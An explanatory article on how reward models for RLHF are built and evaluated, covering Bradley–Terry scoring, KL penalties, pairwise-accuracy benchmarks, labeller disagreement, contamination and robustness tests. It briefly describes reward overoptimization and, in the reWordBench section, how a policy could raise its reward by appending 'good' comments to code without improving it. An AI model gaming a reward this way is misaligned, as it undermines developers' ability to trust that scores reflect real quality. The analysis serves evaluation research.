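# Measuring whether reward models track intended quality

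## What a reward model is and what it is supposed to track

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Language model developers build reward models because they have no formula for most of what they want from an answer. A short program can check a sum, but nobody has written one that checks whether medical advice is clear, honest and safe to follow. A reward model estimates such qualities, based on many examples in which one answer was judged better than another. Developers use the scores to choose among several answers or to train the language model that writes them. They call a language model trained this way the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward.

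Intended quality is what the designers want answers to have, whether or not any label records it. A reward model is useful to the extent that its scores track intended quality. This is hard to check because nobody could write down what intended quality is, so every test has to compare the scores with a substitute.

### Collecting preferences and fitting the scores

The standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect preferences between answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model on the reward model's scores.

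In an invented example, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. Answer A is confident and well organised, explains how often to repeat the dose, warns about liver damage, and gives the dose as 360 milligrams. Answer B is shorter and more hesitant, and gives 180 milligrams. The usual upper limit for a single dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, so B is right and A's dose is double the limit. A labeller sees the two answers side by side and marks one as better.

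Labellers often also mark how much better one answer is than the other. Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work at Anthropic that doesn't allow ties. Most training discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which answer was "chosen" and which "rejected". Meta used the strength when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank. Labellers can also rank more than two answers at a time. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

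Not all labels come from people. In mathematics, a developer can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models partly on 270,000 pairs in which the language model GPT-4o had picked the better answer. The label "chosen" is relative, whatever its source. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative rather than correct, and that both may be wrong.

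To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength and treats each choice as a noisy reading of the difference. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a labeller picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

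If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point higher, it gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. If A scores two points higher, it gives 88%.

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number, the score. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's predicted probability. This loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, 0.31 when it leads by one, 0.69 when the scores are level, and 1.31 when the chosen answer trails by one. Wrongly ordered pairs therefore influence training most, but widening the gap in a correctly ordered pair still reduces the loss somewhat.

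The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to the parent's question would leave every prediction unchanged. For testing, this means that a score of 3 has no meaning by itself and may not be equivalent to a 3 on another prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

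The most common test is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labelled better. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition that uses only the sign of the gap between the two scores and ignores its size, so predicted preferences of 50.1%, 73% and 88% all count the same. Disagreement among labellers also limits accuracy. If labellers split 73 to 27 on some kind of pair, a reward model that predicts the split exactly will still disagree with 27% of the individual labels.

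The single score also hides differences between labellers' preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats labellers as having private reward functions, which the fitting step combines into one. Suppose 60% of labellers always want the brief answer and 40% always want the full one. The fitted model scores the brief answer about 0.4 higher, the same gap it would give if every labeller chose the brief answer 60% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such reward learning can work like a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for weighing some people's wishes against others'.

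### Reward models that write out a judgement

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgement before giving its verdict or score. An ordinary chat model can serve as one if given suitable instructions. Lambert reproduces the prompt from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. The prompt instructs the model to compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, explain its judgement briefly, and end with a code for A, B or a tie. Generative reward models can also rate one answer at a time. Malik and colleagues had models pick the best of four answers and also rate each answer alone, then reported the setting in which each model performed better.

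Developers also train models specifically to judge answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many of these, including verifiers that assess whether mathematical proofs are complete and rigorous. A judge's written analysis gives a human checker something to examine. In the paracetamol case, the analysis might multiply 12 by 15 and reject answer A because of the result, or it might discuss A's thoroughness at length and include no arithmetic. An ordinary reward model would give the checker only a score, such as 2.3.

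### How the scores change what users see

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the language model's weights. Developers sample N answers to a prompt, score each one with the reward model, and keep the one with the highest score. Like accuracy, best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but it is much more sensitive to errors at the top of that order. If the reward model badly overrates one answer out of sixteen, that answer can be the one selected, even if it ranks the other fifteen well.

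RLHF changes the policy's weights. The policy generates answers to a set of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. The size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their direction, because training raises the probability of an answer more when its score is far above the average than when it is just above. If the reward model gives A the higher score, training shifts the policy towards whatever features earned A that score. The harm then extends beyond one parent getting the wrong dose, because those features will also appear in answers to other questions.

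Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, into kinds of text on which nobody ever checked the scores. Developers therefore charge it for moving. In the form that Razin and colleagues give, training maximises

$$\text{average score} - \lambda \times \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

where KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the price. KL divergence measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the starting model's. To compute it, one takes answers from the policy, finds for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and averages. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability.

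Suppose the starting model produces answers A and B half the time each, and the reward model scores A one point higher. A policy that produces A 90% of the time has a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Its average score is 0.4 higher. At λ = 0.05, a value Malik and colleagues used with PPO, the KL penalty is only about 0.02. So the penalty does little to prevent a single bad choice between two answers the starting model was already likely to give. It has more effect on large departures from the starting model, but it contains no information about which dose is safe. Razin and colleagues describe the hope that raising the proxy reward will raise the true reward too. Researchers call it overoptimization when the reward model's score keeps rising while intended quality falls.

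Best-of-N also has a KL divergence, even though it changes no weights, because always keeping the top answer alters how often each kind of answer reaches the user. Malik and colleagues note that this allows some comparisons between best-of-N and PPO.

Where the answers come from makes a difference to any test. On-policy answers are ones sampled from the policy under training, and off-policy answers come from any other source: other models, people, an older version of the same system. During RLHF the reward model scores only on-policy answers, whereas benchmarks mostly hold off-policy ones. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy measured on a benchmark may mislead if the two differ substantially. A reward model might reliably mark down the crude errors of an older model, such as a dose of 3,600 milligrams, and still miss the doubled dose that the current policy tends to produce. (Lambert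 also uses "on-policy" more loosely, of preference data collected from the current family of models.)

### Four things that "quality" may mean

Razin and colleagues work with two quantities, the reward model's score and an unknown ground-truth reward, and assume that the preference data reflect the ground truth. That assumption is reasonable for proving theorems, but testing a reward model requires separating labels, expert opinions and outcomes as versions of the "truth", because they can all differ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes part of this distinction by describing the reward model as an approximation of human preferences, not of the ground-truth reward, which nobody observes.

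The reward model's score is the easiest thing to observe. If the model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, it predicts that 73% of labellers would choose A, not that A is right about paracetamol.

The recorded label depends on how it was made. A labeller with a few minutes and no medical training may well pick A. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements made under instructions and time pressure, and notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models independently judge each answer's accuracy, kept a label only when both agreed, and included answers with subtle errors, often deep in the text. That procedure would probably label B as the better answer in the paracetamol pair. The same one-point gap in favour of A would then count as a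 success under the hurried labeller's label and a failure under the benchmark's.

The label is meant to stand in for the judgement a rater would reach with time and expertise. For example, a paediatric pharmacist would do the multiplication and choose B. Often nobody has paid for that judgement, and sometimes it is unobtainable. Yang and colleagues note that when tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors.

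The ultimate goal is for the child to get a safe and effective dose. The pharmacist judges only the text of an answer, and an answer that an expert would pass as correct can still lead to the wrong dose. For example, if the parent has a syrup with 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres, the right amount is 7.5 millilitres, but answer B leaves a tired parent to work that out at night.

Score, label, considered judgement and goal form a chain, and a given test examines only one link of it. Pairwise-accuracy benchmarks compare the score with the label. Robustness tests do too, by rewriting A or B without changing which is better and checking whether the scores keep their order. Checks of a generative reward model's reasons stay close to the same link, testing whether a verdict that matches the label is based on the arithmetic or the tone. Studies that train a policy use a gold reward, often a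 second reward model, as a stand-in for intended quality. They test the scores on the policy's own answers, which benchmarks rarely cover, but the gold reward replaces the label, and the studies can't detect errors in it.

None of these would help if the labels favoured A. A reward model that agreed with the hurried labeller 100% of the time would rank the double dose first every time. To detect this, experts have to go over the same pairs slowly so that the labels can be compared with their considered judgement, a check that doesn't involve the reward model. Checking whether considered judgement matches the goal requires evidence from outside the text, such as how much paracetamol the child was actually given, and no such record exists for most of the questions people ask a language model.

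## Pairwise-accuracy benchmarks

A benchmark for reward models is a fixed set of prompts and answers, with labels for which answer is better. It tests how well a reward model's scores match those labels, and it is cheaper than the full test, which is to train a language model on the scores and then evaluate that model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call the full test prohibitively expensive in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

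Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the answer labelled as better gets the higher score, so random scores give 50%. Ties count as errors. They hardly matter for an ordinary reward model, whose scores run to several decimals, but they can greatly lower the accuracy of a generative reward model that rates answers on a ten-point scale, where both answers might get a 7.

When a generative reward model is given both answers at once, its verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test on legal questions, therefore runs every pair twice with the order swapped and averages the two results, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%.

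### How each benchmark decides which answer is better

Nathan Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first benchmark for RLHF reward models, in 2024. Frick and colleagues report that it has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, in four groups: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Many pairs came from existing chat benchmarks, and people checked the labels by hand. Other pairs compare working code with buggy code, or contrast prompts that call for a refusal with prompts that don't. RewardBench is now mainly of historical interest, since several open reward models score around 95% on it.

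Frick and colleagues objected to building pairs this way because labels from a language model, even when a person checks them, can carry the checker's own preferences, and because errors deliberately planted in an answer may not resemble the ones language models make unprompted. They designed their two-part benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), to avoid both problems.

One part consists of crowd votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the one they prefer. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons so that 20 strong models appeared equally often. They removed personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and kept 16,038 pairs from 6,120 people, in more than 121 languages. They exclude ties when computing accuracy.

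The other part of PPE uses questions with checkable answers, taken from five public tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each answered a sample of the prompts 32 times, and a program marked every answer right or wrong. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which under 10% or over 90% of a model's answers were right, which left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. For each prompt they drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Both answers in a pair come from the same language model, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger language model. Length doesn't help either, since a baseline that Frick and colleagues call the naive verbosity model got 46% overall and 31% on coding.

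RMB (Zhou et al., 2024) stays closer to ordinary use. According to Malik and colleagues, its prompts are real user queries that had already appeared elsewhere, and it measures agreement with people or with a language model acting as judge. People or language models had graded the rejected answers lower, according to *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026). RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, each as pairs and as longer lists from which the reward model has to pick the best answer. Grading allows tasks that no program can mark, such as creative writing, but a reward model that shares the grader's preferences will do well whether or not those preferences are sound.

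RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are real messages to chatbots that had never been public. In five of its six domains each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to give the right one the highest score. The labels come from a different procedure in each domain:

- **Factuality** (475 prompts) uses the double check by two language models that section 1 described.
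- **Precise instruction following** (160) adds a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter u. A program finds one answer that obeys it and three that don't. Malik and colleagues checked by hand that obeying the constraint hadn't made the answer worse in other ways.
- **Mathematics** (183) uses majority voting among answers to find candidates. The researchers then verified every item themselves.
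- **Safety** (450) uses written rules for when a model should refuse, which GPT-4o applies and people check.
- **Focus** (495) takes its wrong answers from slightly altered versions of the prompt, so they read well but miss the question. Here the researchers checked the method and not each item.
- **Ties** (102) has handwritten questions with many right answers.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt.

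| Benchmark | Prompts | Source of the label | Chance level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | 2,985, many from existing benchmarks | Hand-checked pairs, some built around a known error | 50% | Leading models score about 95%, so it no longer separates them |
| PPE, crowd votes | 16,038 from Chatbot Arena users | One user's vote | 50% | Voters disagree with each other and can be wrong |
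| PPE, correctness | 2,555 from five public tests | A program | 50% in pairs | Covers only questions with checkable answers |
| RMB | Real user queries, already public | Grades from people or language models | 50% in pairs, lower in longer lists | The grader's tastes become the standard |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865, about 70% previously unseen | Programs, hand checks and language models, by domain | 25%, except Ties | Some domains are small, and the questions are now public |

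### Picking one answer out of four

Best-of-four is harder than it sounds. Suppose a reward model wins 90% of its comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one. If its errors were independent, it would beat all three wrong answers with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or about 73% of the time. So a model that is wrong on one pair in ten would be wrong on more than one prompt in four.

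The real figure is usually higher because the three comparisons share the right answer's score. If the reward model badly underrates the right answer, that answer probably loses to all three rivals, but the three losses make only one prompt wrong. With random scoring, independence would predict 0.5³, or 12.5%, but each of the four answers is equally likely to come top, so the chance level is 25%. For the 90% model, the result is about 78% if the errors in all four scores follow the same bell curve, and it would be 90% if every loss fell on the same tenth of the prompts.

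*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used the RMB benchmark to test a reward model that produces a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. On helpfulness, the model picked the best answer 80.0% of the time from two candidates and 68.2% from three. Independent errors would have given 64% with three. On harmlessness, its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 62.5%, where independent errors would have given 55%.

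The Ties domain needs a different rule because a prompt can have several right answers, such as the seven for "Name a color of the rainbow." Malik and colleagues combine two conditions into a weighted score: every right answer must score above every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones.

Suppose a reward model gives these invented scores:

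| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| red | 2.1 |
| green, blue | 2.0 |
| yellow | 1.9 |
| orange, violet | 1.8 |
| indigo | 1.6 |
| pink | 0.9 |
| brown | 0.2 |

The lowest-scoring right answer, indigo, scores above the highest-scoring wrong answer, pink, so the order is correct. The margin between them is 0.7, which is larger than the 0.5 spread from red to indigo, so the item meets both conditions.

If red's score rises to 3.4 and the other scores stay the same, every right answer still scores higher than every wrong one, so pairwise accuracy can't detect the change. But the spread among right answers is now 1.8, and the item fails the second condition. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model now predicts that 86% of labellers would choose red over indigo, and only 67% would choose indigo over pink. Training a policy on these scores would push it more strongly towards saying "red" than towards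 avoiding a wrong colour.

### Scores on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues found that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. For example, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.1% on RewardBench and 76.5% on RewardBench 2. Some of that drop comes from comparing four answers instead of two. By the independence calculation, a model that ranks 95.1% of pairs correctly would rank the correct answer above three others at least 86% of the time, so the change in format explains at most about 9 of the 19 points. The rest presumably comes from harder questions and answers.

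The highest average in Malik and colleagues' table is 84.1%, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters. Scores differ widely between domains. All 21 models score at least 88% on safety and 80% on focus. On precise instruction following, the best score is 66.3%, the median is 45%, and only two models score above 60%. A few lines of code can check most of these constraints, but the wrong answers may be just as fluent and helpful as the right one, which makes them hard to tell apart for a reward model that has mostly learned to score general quality.

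Mathematics is the other domain where scores differ widely, and the type of reward model seems to matter there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a chat model used as a judge, reaches 89.8%, while the leading Skywork model gets 77.6%. A judge can work through the problem in writing before it chooses, while an ordinary reward model has to produce its score without any written working.

These chat models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores in the table are weak evidence of what a judge from late 2026 could do. The newest results come mostly from small research models. The two reward models that Wang and colleagues presented in September 2026 score 65.6% and 65.7%. In *RM-OPD* (October 2026), Su, Pan and colleagues trained separate judges for mathematics, code and safety, then merged their skills into one model of 7 billion parameters. On RewardBench 2, the version built on a DeepSeek model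 scored 70.2% on the safety questions and 79.2% on the mathematics, and the version built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 84.0% and 54.1%. None of these four figures is a score for the whole benchmark. Both versions scored 5 to 8 points higher than the same models trained on all three subjects at once.

Comparing such figures with the official ones is also problematic. Su and colleagues split each best-of-four item into three pairs and had the judge decide each pair separately. Their scores are all whole multiples of 1/450 for safety, which has 450 prompts, and 1/183 for mathematics, which has 183. This suggests that a prompt counted as correct only if the judge chose correctly in all three pairs. This rule wouldn't affect an ordinary reward model, which scores each answer once, so the top-scoring answer wins every pair. But a generative judge writes a new verdict for each pair. If it chose at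 random each time, it would get 12.5% under this rule, compared with 25% if it saw all four answers and picked one at random.

Scoring each pair separately would raise the chance level to 50%, and a score of 90% on that count could correspond to about 73% to 90% in the original format. A RewardBench 2 score therefore means little without knowing how the researchers ran the benchmark. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training judges with human critiques, drops the Ties domain and turns the remaining 1,763 prompts into 5,289 comparisons, so its average covers five domains instead of six. Copied scores can also be unreliable. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the leading Skywork model at 74.5% on RewardBench 2, almost ten points below the figure in the RewardBench 2 paper.

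### Why crowd votes are so hard to predict

Even strong judges do badly on PPE's crowd votes. Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o at 67.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 67.3%, with eight older open reward models between 59% and 64%. One reason is that Frick and colleagues deliberately took the answers from strong language models, most of which had already been through RLHF, so a typical vote is between two decent answers.

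Another reason is the limit that disagreement among labellers sets on accuracy. If a share $p$ of users would vote for answer A over answer B, the best a reward model can do is side with the majority, which agrees with a randomly chosen voter with probability

$$\max(p,\ 1-p)$$

Two randomly chosen voters agree with each other with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Researchers usually report only how often annotators agree with each other, which gives a range for the ceiling on accuracy rather than a single value. Wang and colleagues, for example, cite agreement of about 63% on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. If annotators split 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair, they would agree 63% of the time and the ceiling would be 75.5%. If they were instead unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, agreement would still be 63%, but the ceiling would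 also be 63%.

Wang and colleagues also looked at datasets in which several people judged the same answers. In MultiPref, raters took opposite sides on which answer was better overall in 45.6% of pairs. A single dissenter is enough for a pair to count, so this is not the chance that two raters disagree. On harmlessness, the raters were fully consistent for 87% of examples. In HelpSteer2, where people rate single answers from 0 to 4, the helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points in 43.5% of cases. The ceiling on accuracy therefore depends a lot on the quality being judged, and it will be lower for a benchmark about overall preference than for one about harm.

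The ceiling for PPE itself is unknown. Each of its pairs has one vote, from the user who wrote the prompt, so there is no way to measure how often a second user would have agreed. But the ceiling is above 68%, because Liu and colleagues' Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B scores 70.6%. Smaller models in the same series score 65.3%, 67.6% and 69.5%, in order of increasing size. With about 16,000 votes, the sampling error is only around 0.4 points.

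That means disagreement can account for at most about 29 of the 32 points separating GPT-4o from 100%. If the ceiling were 75%, disagreement would account for 25 points and the judge's own errors for the other 7. I would guess that disagreement explains most of the gap, but testing that would require repeated votes on the same pairs.

A higher score on crowd votes is also not always an improvement. A Chatbot Arena user could make the same mistake as the hurried labeller who preferred the double dose of paracetamol, and a judge that multiplied out the dose correctly would then be marked wrong. PPE's correctness questions don't have this problem. The best scores on them in 2024 were similar to those on crowd votes, at 69% for Athene-RM-70B and 68% for Claude 3.5, but the errors were failures to tell right answers from wrong ones and did not come from disagreement among voters. By 2025 the Skywork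 model built on Qwen3-8B had reached 75.1%.

### Contamination

A benchmark score is misleading if the reward model has already been exposed to the questions, most simply because test pairs ended up in its training data. This can happen by accident, since developers collect preference data from dozens of public sources. Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect new votes from Chatbot Arena at any time, which would largely remove the effect of a leak. A set of hand-checked pairs is much harder to replace.

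Many reward model benchmarks take their prompts from the tests that developers later use to grade the trained policy. Even when the answers are new, such a benchmark may seem to predict the policy's results partly because the prompts overlap. To avoid this, Malik and colleagues used unreleased user messages and checked them for overlap with twenty widely used tests. This protected the results in their own paper, but once the benchmark was public, later developers could train on it.

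Developers can also fit a benchmark without seeing its questions, by repeatedly keeping whichever training recipe scores best. There are signs that this happened to the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues trained reward models without tuning them to either version of the benchmark, and found that scores on the two versions correlated more strongly for these models than for other developers' models. They take this as a possible sign that outside developers had optimised for version 1. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on seven newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the top of the ranking reflected much less independent progress than it appeared to.

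### Long answers

Most of these benchmarks use answers no longer than a few hundred words. Long-form RewardBench, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, uses answers that average around 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning.

For the first four subjects, GPT-4o wrote grading criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen answer was better than each of three rejected ones. For reasoning, a rule checked the solution. Each right answer in that subject is paired with only one wrong answer because the researchers couldn't find three for every prompt. The overall score therefore mixes questions with chance levels of 25% and 50%.

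A Skywork reward model with only 3 billion parameters has the top score, 74.9%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4%. I don't think the order of these three means much.

The Skywork model scored 87.5% on question answering, where every model outside its family scored below 62%, but on retrieved documents it had the lowest score of any model in the table, 57.3%. Chosen answers are also longer on average than rejected ones in all five subjects, by more than 40% in question answering. Huang and colleagues reasonably reply that detail is a virtue in a long answer, but the benchmark can't distinguish a reward model that rewards useful detail from one that rewards length.

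How a judge gave its verdict affected its score more than which judge was used. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6% when it picked the best answer from the list and 40.8% when it rated each answer separately, mainly because it often gave several answers the same rating. Some judges trained specifically for pairwise comparison often failed to produce a valid verdict, including Skywork-Critic, which failed in about 70% of cases.

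In a more controlled experiment, Huang and colleagues generated answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and inserted false or harmful statements at different points. The matching "chosen" answer had a true or harmless statement in the same place. GPT-4o became less accurate as answers grew longer, and missed more errors in the middle than at either end. An ordinary Skywork reward model was less affected by length, but was more accurate when the error came near the end. If a policy were trained on such scores, its mistakes would often go unpenalized in the parts of a long answer where the scorer is less accurate. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to research reports.

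### Individual users' preferences

The benchmarks described so far all assume that one answer is better for everybody. Personalized RewardBench (Ma et al., April 2026) drops this assumption. It has 2,830 pairs of answers on arts, lifestyle and society. Each prompt comes from a particular user, along with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen answer to satisfy the list and the rejected answer to avoid satisfying it. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's wishes, giving the chosen answers between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected answers about 1.5.

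Gemini 3 Flash got the best result, 75.9% on the lifestyle questions, and scored 72.4% on arts and 75.5% on society. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models do poorly on personal preferences. But the main test doesn't give the reward models the user's profile, so their scores can only reflect what people usually want. Ma and colleagues left the profile out because ordinary reward models aren't trained to use one, and adding it made their scores worse.

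It is more surprising, then, that the scores are so far above 50%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal wishes and general preferences. Another possible reason is that the rejected answers were slightly worse in general. On the society questions, human raters gave them 4.30 for helpfulness, against 4.97 for the chosen answers. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a further advantage because it wrote all the answers, although Ma and colleagues report checks that found no stylistic shortcut. Reward models they trained specifically for personalisation did no better, scoring from 49% to 68%. The 75.9% is best read as a measure of how well general preferences predict one person's. Testing whether a reward model adapts to its user would require giving it information about that user.

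## Tests of robustness to wording, style and small errors

Pairwise accuracy doesn't show which features of the answers led to a reward model's choice. Robustness tests help identify those features by changing an answer in a controlled way and recording how the score responds. The score should stay the same when only surface features such as wording or layout change (invariance), but it should change when a small edit alters the answer's quality, such as by introducing one wrong number in a dose (sensitivity).

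A reward model can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose the answer about paracetamol comes in four versions. The dose is either right or double the limit, and the text is either one plain sentence or a polished page with headings. Three invented reward models score them as follows:

| Version | Flat model | Polish-led model | Dose-led model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, plain | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
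| Wrong dose, plain | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Right dose, polished | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Wrong dose, polished | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The flat model's score doesn't change with style, but the model is useless because its score doesn't change with the dose either. The polish-led model scores the wrong dose half a point lower in either style, so it passes a test of sensitivity to the dose. But it adds 1.5 points for polish, so it scores the polished wrong dose above the plain right one. The dose-led model adds 0.4 points for polish and 1.5 for the right dose, so it never ranks a wrong dose above a right one. Whether the 0.4 points are a fault depends on whether polish helps the parent.

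### Changing the surface

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters answer pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better.

| Type | Number | Examples | A large drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, from templates | 9 | Adding quotation marks or a meaningless web link; putting the prompt into a simple cipher | 92% to 19%, for a cipher that shifts each letter by two |
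| Naturalistic | 10 | Paraphrase, typos, translation into Spanish and back, look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90% to 51%, for look-alike letters |
| Aimed at one domain | 9 | Comments in code, swapped answer formats in mathematics, jailbreak prompts | 96% to 10%, for misleading comments in code |

They measure robustness as the difference in pairwise accuracy before and after a transformation, using only the pairs it applies to. They compare rankings rather than raw scores because some changes make an answer slightly worse. For example, adding ten quotation marks to each end makes both answers look equally odd, so their order should stay the same. They tested seven ordinary reward models and three generative ones, all near the top of the RewardBench ranking in December 2024.

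The clearest result comes from the mathematics problems in RewardBench, where the right solution always gives its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 95% to 73%. The mathematics hadn't changed, so part of the model's original accuracy must have come from recognising the box.

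The largest drops come from adversarial changes. In one, every line of the working code ends with the comment "bad" and every line of the faulty code ends with "good". The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 96% to 10%, and even the most resistant of the ten models, a generative one, fell from 98% to 63%. When both answers carried the comment "bad", accuracy changed by 7 points or less for eight of the ten models. So comments alone do little harm, but most of the models score code higher when its comments praise it. A policy could raise its reward by writing "good" after each line without improving the code.

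Other drops are harder to interpret. A reward model may do worse on a prompt written in cipher because it can't decode it, not because style misled it. But failing to read the prompt would explain a fall towards 50% better than a fall to 19%. The same Skywork model fell 16 points under automatic paraphrase, though Wu and colleagues note that such rewrites aren't guaranteed to keep exactly the same meaning. Ordinary typos did less damage, and no model fell by more than 11 points when a character was deleted from 30% of the words.

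A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a reward model is stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If ten right verdicts in a hundred become wrong and ten wrong ones become right, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the verdicts have flipped. A large gain can also show a lack of robustness, as when QRM-Llama3.1-8B improved from 70% to 91% on code when both answers carried the comment "bad". Wu and colleagues also found large shifts in raw scores even when the ranking of the answers stayed the same. They suggest that such shifts could make RLHF unstable.

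### What training for consistency recovered

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. Their training data consists of rated answers rather than pairs, so the basic loss is the squared error against the rating. They added a penalty for inconsistency:

$$(\text{score of answer} - \text{rating})^2 + \alpha\,(\text{score of answer} - \text{score of paraphrase})^2$$

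With α = 10, inconsistency costs ten times as much as an equally large error against the rating.

| RewardBench group | Standard training: before and after changes | Drop | Consistency training: before and after changes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6%, 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5%, 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Hard chat | 70.6%, 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4%, 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6%, 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9%, 73.1% | 5.8 |
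| Reasoning | 86.6%, 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9%, 69.1% | 15.8 |

Consistency training roughly halves the drop on hard chat, but more than half of that improvement comes from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose by 3.6 points. On safety, the consistency-trained model is worse both before and after the changes, and its drop is smaller only because its original accuracy was lower. The flat model in the first table would have no drop.

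But the gains in the other three groups extend to changes that the model never saw in training. On chat, the average drop across all changes except paraphrase fell from 15.9 points to 8.3. When each model chose among 64 sampled answers, a language model judge preferred the new model's picks to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs that differed by at most three tokens, and the new model still won 52% to 58% of the time.

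### Small errors in different styles

reWordBench applies most of its changes to both answers alike, so it rarely sets a well-dressed wrong answer against a plain right one. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a benchmark around that contest. One of their examples is about Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48 on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement" is wrong and scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence, with a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

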